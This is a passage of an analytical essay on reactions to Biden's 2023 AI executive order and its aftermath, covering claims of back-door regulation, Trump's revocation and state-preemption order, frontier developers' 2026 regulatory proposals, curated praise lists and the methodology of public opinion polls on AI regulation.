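| "Short overlapping timelines" would leave too little time for outside input and lead to badly informed rules | Chamber | Deadlines mostly between 90 and 365 days |
| The FTC and CFPB might "do as they please" | Chamber | Encouragement to use powers they already had |
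| Duties on private companies were "not well calibrated" to serious risks | SIIA | Reports on the largest models and computing clusters |
| FTC action on competition would weaken American leadership | SIIA | Encouragement to consider using its powers |
| A review led by Homeland Security could impede AI in classrooms | SIIA | A review of critical infrastructure, but also separate guidance from the Education Department |

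The most practical complaint was about deadlines. OMB gave the public about five weeks to comment on its long draft guidance for federal agencies, and agencies can issue guidance without a formal comment period. But the Commerce Department sought public comments on open models and the permanent reporting rule.

Smaller companies complained about who had been consulted before the signing. Ian Swanson, the head of the security company Protect AI, called the order a good first step but told FedScoop that the White House needed to hear from more than "the big three or big five technology companies". GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* argued that incumbents had helped design a "battering ram of regulation" and that newcomers would face a much higher barrier. It also warned that so many agencies acting at once would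 catch companies in a "regulatory crossfire".

In *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023), Americans for Prosperity accused Biden of copying Europe's technology policy. The European Union was then preparing to ban some uses of AI and impose binding duties on many others, which Biden had not done.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the alarm by pointing out that the order mostly requested reports. In December testimony to a House committee, Goodloe (2023) called the reporting duties important new obligations, but said their effects would depend on how officials carried them out. Reports can lead to rules, so Mowshowitz's point does not fully answer people who worry about what agencies will do with the reports.

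### How guidance might become regulation

Thierer made that argument most fully in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published on the day of the signing. He did not object to NIST's AI risk management framework as long as it remained voluntary, and he liked the visa provisions. But Biden had told many agencies to write or use guidance on AI, and Thierer expected them to gradually turn that guidance into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime".

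Thierer described two ways this could happen. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any market, and he thought Biden's warnings about widespread harm would encourage it to become the country's main AI regulator. Agencies could also put requirements into contracts and grants. A company that wanted government business would have to follow them, and might then find it cheaper to build every product the same way. Congress would have approved none of this, and companies would have trouble challenging advice that was officially optional. He later said in the R Street Institute's *As AI booms, fear spreads that Biden is undercutting U.S. industry* that "so much AI regulation is going to happen off the books".

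The history of cybersecurity gives this argument some support. According to Liu, Barack Obama told NIST in 2013 to write a cybersecurity framework, which it published in 2014 for voluntary use. By 2016 officials had built it into the annual audits of federal agencies. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to use it, and OMB could flag or cut the technology budgets of those that did badly. Contractors followed, and states including Ohio and Utah then gave companies a legal defense after a data breach if their security met recognized standards such as NIST's.

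Liu presents this history as a success and wants AI policy to follow the same path. She and Thierer agree on the mechanism but not on whether it is desirable. However, the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most private companies, and the states that gave it legal effect did so by passing laws in public.

### The revocation as a test

Several critics had predicted that a new president could easily undo the order. Wolfe (2023) made this point in *Safety First* two days after the signing, and Thierer told Congress that a successor could change the order "with the stroke of a pen". Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

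The revocation came too early to settle the argument about back-door regulation. NIST's cybersecurity framework took four years to go from Obama's instruction to a requirement for agencies, while Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months. In that time the Commerce Department openly proposed binding rules on model reports and on foreign customers of cloud companies, with public comment on both, but finished neither. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, but it had begun that case before the order and relied on powers it had held for decades.

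Thierer's prediction about government contracts was more accurate. In the autumn of 2024 OMB issued a memo on how agencies should put requirements on AI risk into their contracts. Trump's OMB replaced that memo in April 2025, but his administration also sought to set requirements for AI through contracts. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal contractors to supply only systems "free from top-down ideological bias", a condition that the ACLU feared could censor how AI discusses race, gender or climate. Thierer had warned in 2023 against using purchasing rules to impose political preferences.

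Also in 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that helped companies defend themselves if they followed NIST's AI framework. This again gave guidance legal force, but through a state legislature, so Trump could not revoke the law when he revoked the order.

NetChoice's claim that the order endangered any investment in AI is poorly supported. By Stanford University's count, private investment in American AI companies rose from about $67 billion in 2023 to about $109 billion in 2024, while the order was in force. Investment might have grown faster without the order, but officials did not shut anything down.

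After the order was revoked, its supporters mostly defended particular parts of it. The ACLU argued that OMB's guidance still had a basis in statute, and NTI tried to protect the AI Safety Institute. Venture capitalists at Andreessen Horowitz celebrated the new policy. Thierer told Lawfare in 2025 that the administration had arrived with "one singular promise" on AI, to eliminate Biden's order, and had kept it. Anthropic supported state transparency laws and asked for a federal standard, according to a later account by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

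### Trump's order against state AI laws

By late 2025 at least 38 states had passed AI laws. Trump responded on 11 December with Executive Order 14365, which aimed to replace differing state rules with one national policy. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explains, he could not cancel state laws himself. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify states whose laws would make them ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override many state rules but not others, including those on child safety.

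Eight civil-rights organizations opposed the order in a joint statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference said the groups would oppose any ban on state and local rules as long as the country had "no federal safeguards to speak of". They argued that only an act of Congress, and not a president's wishes, can override state law. Congress had just declined to pass one. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to put a ban into the annual defense bill also failed. (The statement calls Trump's order number 14179, which is the number of his January 2025 order on AI.)

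Safety advocates also had reason to object, because states were passing the rules on catastrophic risk that Congress had not. The Future of Life Institute opposed the order. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter took no explicit position, but noted that the promised federal framework was "unspecified" and that industry pressure had already helped to weaken or defeat ambitious state bills. Rights groups and safety advocates, whose priorities had differed in 2023, now shared an interest in protecting states' power to act.

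NetChoice applauded Trump, arguing that startups would struggle under 50 sets of rules. Two years earlier it had accused Biden of using AI to expand presidential power. Rights groups, which had asked Biden to use his authority as fully as possible, now warned against presidential overreach. Biden's critics and Trump's both accepted that a president can direct federal agencies and objected when he tried to go further without Congress, though each side noticed the problem more readily when it disliked the policy.

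NetChoice was right that differing state laws cost companies money. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights agreed in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, but objected that Trump had offered no coherent federal rules to replace those laws. The center thought companies would use the legal uncertainty to treat state safeguards as optional. Thierer had asked Congress in 2024 to override conflicting state laws, a step that would have avoided that uncertainty.

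States kept passing laws for large AI developers after the federal government dropped a single reporting duty. New York's RAISE Act became law later that December. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Anthropic supported both laws and California's SB 53.

### Developers and mandatory testing

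According to Liu, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing. In *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework*, the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, hoped the review would stay voluntary. It said a compulsory review like the one for new drugs would be unworkable and especially harmful to startups.

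By contrast, Amodei argued that month that Trump should have required tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He compared advanced models to airplanes, which must be tested before manufacturers can sell them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. In a companion document, Anthropic (2026) said that any federal override of state law should be narrow, and that following federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

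OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had described the override of state law in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would need. If Congress enacted the override first, companies could escape state rules before a federal replacement was working.

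Anthropic faced similar criticism in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, because he thought lawmakers would treat a company's draft as its request. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

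On 30 November Amodei published a more demanding set of principles. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a general pause but called for legislation on risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test every frontier model. Officials could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. They would have to follow a defined procedure so that they could not make arbitrary decisions in secret.

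Amodei's proposal is close to the licensing that Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had requested in October 2023, and to the proof of safety that Biden had promised in his speech but left out of the order. But the 2023 proposal would also have required tests for discrimination and manipulation, while Amodei's list covers biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national-security risks. A law based on his list would do little for the tenants and job applicants whom rights groups were worried about.

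David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he had argued for disciplining AI companies through product liability instead of a system of government approval. Liability would not solve the problem of disasters that cost more than any company could pay.

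Founders had made the same accusation of capture against Biden's order, which only required the largest developers to send reports. The accusation is more convincing against some of Amodei's proposals. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. If every company had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, the leader might keep its lead. But if the wait applied only to the most capable models, it would let others catch up with the leader. Mandatory outside testing is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because Anthropic would be among the first companies that officials could block. Karpf's main objection was that an AI company should not be designing the rules at all, whatever its motives.

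Other developers' support is difficult to judge. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. AIAIAI.FYI, summarizing Axios, reported that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits, and that OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. Companies can support limits in general without accepting the ones Amodei proposes.

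Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto whatever they passed. But Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate on safety.

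## What the published statements and polls can show

Developers' public support for regulation was as hard to interpret in 2023 as it is now. Most reactions to Biden's order were press statements or social-media posts written quickly on the day he signed it, and many of the writers hoped to influence the guidance that agencies were about to draft.

### Verdicts written in a day

The White House page of praise for the order has 27 entries, 26 of them dated the day it was signed. FedScoop noted that the order runs to nearly 20,000 words, so few of the people on the page can have studied it before they commented. In its entry, a post linking to the fact sheet, the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote that the White House "will release" the order later that day.

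Many entries were general enough to apply to almost any AI policy. Representative Ted Lieu's was more informative, because he named three places where Biden had used NIST's risk framework. In July, Lieu and two colleagues had asked the administration to use it.

Many of these organizations also had access to the administration and good reason to protect that access. Vice President Harris met consumer, labor and civil-rights leaders in July 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris’s Meeting* (2023), they told her about women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. In their statements, Microsoft, Alphabet and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA all either hoped for or promised further work with the government.

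The praise may have been sincere, but these groups risked nothing by offering it, and they could have lost access to officials by criticizing the order. The ACLU's "deep concerns" about policing are therefore better evidence of what it thought than a polite welcome would have been.

### Four collections of reactions

Anyone who looks up the reactions today will probably find them in a collection, and whoever compiled it had a particular purpose or readership.

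| Collection | Who chose the quotations | Who appears | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House list | The administration | Democrats in Congress, companies, unions, research and advocacy groups | Republicans, the ACLU, Fight for the Future, NetChoice, safety advocates |
| CNBC article | Journalists interested mainly in fairness | Ten people, including rights advocates, researchers and investors | Safety advocates, the largest developers |
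| FedScoop article | Journalists who cover government technology | Three trade-group officials, a startup founder and two policy experts | Rights groups, safety advocates |
| Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order* | A blogger worried about catastrophic risk | Mostly founders, investors and researchers posting on social media | Rights groups, unions |

Each of these accounts leaves out at least one of the three camps. CNBC described a dispute in which civil-society groups found the order too weak and industry found it too strong. The article mentioned catastrophic risk only through Andrew Ng's complaint about "overhyped dangers", and it quoted nobody who took those dangers seriously. Two people in the article rejected the choice between safety and innovation. One of them, Reggie Townsend, who sat on a committee that advises the president on AI, thought clear expectations could lead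 to more innovation.

FedScoop reported that AI experts and government leaders had largely welcomed the order, but most of its article covered trade groups that had not. Alondra Nelson told FedScoop that Biden had found a "sweet spot" in which everyone liked some parts and disliked others.

Mowshowitz said he collected what reached him through his usual channels and included every horrified reaction he came across. But angry people are more likely to post, and others are more likely to share their posts. His collection is therefore good evidence of what alarmed founders argued, but not of how many there were.

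### What the White House cut from the Chamber's statement

On the day of the signing, Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce issued a statement of about 275 words. The White House quoted 29 of them. The Chamber's *AI EO Timeline* (2023) includes the full text.

| Paragraph | What Quaadman wrote | On the White House list? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competition with China is fierce, and the order is a step toward a good framework, "but more work needs to be done" | No |
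| 2 | The Chamber appreciates the priorities on skilled workers, coordination and standards | Yes, in full |
| 3 | "Substantive and process problems still exist", including rushed deadlines and the risk that agencies will exceed their powers | No |
| 4 | The Chamber has offered its own roadmap and looks forward to working with the government | No |

The White House quoted the statement's second paragraph accurately but stopped just before the word "However", which made a mixed review look like an endorsement.

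FedScoop, by contrast, quoted the reservations and summarized the praise in a few words. It also quoted Quaadman as wanting agencies to "abide by Supreme Court rulings", an uncontroversial request, but in the posted text he named the major questions doctrine, a much more pointed warning that companies might sue.

Others were also more positive on the White House list than in the press. Maya Wiley said on the list that she was gratified, while CNBC quoted her saying that the order must not be "the only step". The security company Protect AI co-signed a statement on the list that praised the order's "sound framework", but its chief executive complained to FedScoop about who had been consulted.

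The White House left some reservations in the statements it published. One was Representative Suzan DelBene's remark that executive action "can only take us so far", which did Biden no harm because he was also asking Congress for laws. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, came closer to criticizing the order when it said there was "much ground to cover" on accountability, transparency and safety.

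### Safety advocates and the White House list

The White House list includes no organization concerned mainly with catastrophic AI risk, although the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both saw value in the order. It does include Dan Correa, head of the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded in 1945 because of the dangers of atomic energy. He said the federation did not think AI was "that kind of existential threat".

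Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, was the only person on the list to call AI an existential threat. She thought suitable regulation would keep people, not machines, in charge.

The administration may have wanted to avoid an association with talk of extinction, although the order itself gives a model's evasion of human control as an example of a serious risk. The two safety groups also discussed the order in newsletters, which are harder to quote than press statements. A missed deadline would not explain their absence, because the White House added an entry dated 1 November.

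The list did not disclose that some of the praise came from people with ties to the administration's AI policy. Correa's colleague Divyansh Kaushik had worked on parts of the order, and Adobe had advised on it. The list identifies Nelson as a fellow at the Center for American Progress but omits that she used to lead the White House science office.

### Companies that belonged to several trade groups

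NetChoice attacked the order, but Axios noticed that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to industry groups that welcomed it. Google had connections to four different reactions:

| Who spoke | Reaction |
|---|---|
| NetChoice | The order endangered any investment in AI |
| SIIA | Support, with concerns about innovation and competition policy |
| TechNet | The order would strengthen American leadership in AI |
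| Google itself | Still reviewing the order |

Meta and Google's membership in NetChoice shows that they were willing to support a group that attacked Biden's executive order, but not that they agreed with the attack. NetChoice is best known for suing states over their social-media laws, and those lawsuits probably matter more to the two companies than the group's opinion of one order.

Even if nobody planned it, the arrangement lets a company stay on good terms with the White House while a trade group argues for lighter rules. Axios expected the companies' positions to become clearer as agencies carried out the order.

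### The AI Policy Institute's poll

The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's* reported that 69 percent of voters supported the then-new order and 15 percent opposed it. Support was 65 percent among independents and 64 percent among Republicans. The institute is a safety advocate and had an interest in showing that the public supported regulation. Daniel Colson founded the think tank to advocate oversight of AI because of its potential catastrophic risks.

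The institute surveyed 1,132 registered voters through Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents, and weighted their answers to match the expected electorate of 2024. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of

0.98 ÷ √1,132 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

The institute reported a margin of error of 3.8 points, probably because weighting makes a sample less precise. A simple random sample of about 665 people would have the same margin. That is easily precise enough to show that supporters outnumbered opponents, but not to show whether the views of independents and Republicans differed. The margin accounts only for chance, not for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't, or for the effect of the questions.

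The institute's announcement does not give the interview dates or the exact wording, and its summary of the questions raises doubts. In that summary, 71 percent thought testing and monitoring of large training runs were important and should be stronger, while 10 percent thought such requirements restricted companies too much. A voter who thought Biden had got the balance right would fit neither description. The institute also said one of the most popular provisions would stop companies from training powerful models "without Americans' knowledge", but the order required companies to inform the Commerce Department, not the public.

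The order's screening requirement for synthetic DNA did not cover companies without federal funding. Voters thought, by 61 percent to 12, that these companies should also have to buy from suppliers that screen orders.

### Polls by organizations without a stake

Ipsos (2023), a commercial polling company, asked 1,120 adults about ten AI policies on 7 and 8 November. These are six of them:

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
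|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and tests for safe AI | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Standards for detecting AI-made content | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| Guidance to prevent discrimination in housing, benefits and contractors' use of AI | 71% | 13% | 15% |
| Best practices for AI in criminal justice | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| Easier immigration for AI experts | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| More federal money for AI research | 48% | 36% | 16% |

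Ipsos published the results as *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI*, but the question mentioned neither Biden nor the order. It also left out the duty to report large training runs, which critics had attacked more than anything else. Ipsos had no stake in the result, yet it took most of its descriptions almost word for word from the White House fact sheet. Few people will oppose a policy described as "responsible use". Support was lowest for the two policies with an obvious cost or controversy, research spending and immigration.

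In an Ipsos poll, more than 70 percent of both Republicans and Democrats supported the order's guidance on discrimination. Conservative critics had attacked this part of the order for promoting "equity", a word Ipsos did not use in its question.

Many respondents probably knew little about the subject. AP-NORC (2023), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,017 adults from a panel of randomly selected households from 19 to 23 October. It found that 54 percent had heard little or nothing about AI chatbots or tools. Between 21 and 30 percent chose the option of neither favoring nor opposing each of eight proposed limits on AI-generated content, most of them related to politics or the media.

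Most proposals to regulate AI poll well. In another survey, Ipsos' *We are worried about irresponsible uses of AI*, 74 percent of respondents favored requiring developers to have a license or certificate, and 77 percent favored making companies disclose information such as their data sources. Biden's order contained neither rule. Both had more support than the order received in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

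In 2026 the institute asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, a much stronger measure than Biden's reporting duty. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI* reports that 68 percent were in favor, including 76 percent of Democrats, 63 percent of independents and 64 percent of Republicans. Support overall, among independents and among Republicans was in each case within two points of the matching figure for Biden's order. Most people in 2023 were therefore probably expressing a general wish for oversight rather than judging what Biden had signed.

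The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland used a better method, giving 3,610 registered voters a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking about AI policies. More than eight in ten Republicans and Democrats still supported each of three proposals on deepfakes, so support for regulation can persist after people hear the objections.

Opinions of the order itself also seem to have depended partly on who issued it. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 43 percent of Republicans favored repealing it, 20 points more than among Democrats. Yet only 3 percent of Trump voters in the same poll wanted to remove all regulations on AI. In 2023, the journalist Matthew Yglesias had suggested that it was better not to cover the administration's work on AI safety much, because publicity would lead Republicans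 to oppose it.

### Comments, lobbying reports and later conduct

Formal comments to agencies reveal more than press statements because commenters have to respond to a specific text and explain what they would change. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation told Axios on the day of the signing that the order's direction was clear but its implementation uncertain. When the Commerce Department proposed its permanent reporting rule in 2024, she objected to the use of compute thresholds. The Chamber's request for annual instead of quarterly reports was also much more specific than its complaint about "process problems".

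Comments are still advocacy, and an organization may ask for more than it expects to get. Companies can also let their trade groups comment for them, which makes their own views as hard to identify as they were when the order was signed.

A lobbying report that mentions the order would show that a company cared about it, but not whether the company wanted it strengthened or repealed. Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose every quarter which issues they worked on, which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, and roughly how much money was involved, but not which side they took.

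Draft legislation can reveal more than public statements, since it shows what a company is prepared to put into law. For instance, critics considered Anthropic's leaked 2026 bill weak for a company that had publicly called for strong rules.

Organizations' actions after the revocation also help show what they valued, because by then nobody could win favor at the White House by defending Biden's policies. The ACLU, one of the order's sharper critics on policing, defended OMB's guidance in April 2025. That is better evidence that it valued the minimum practices than any statement from the week of the signing.
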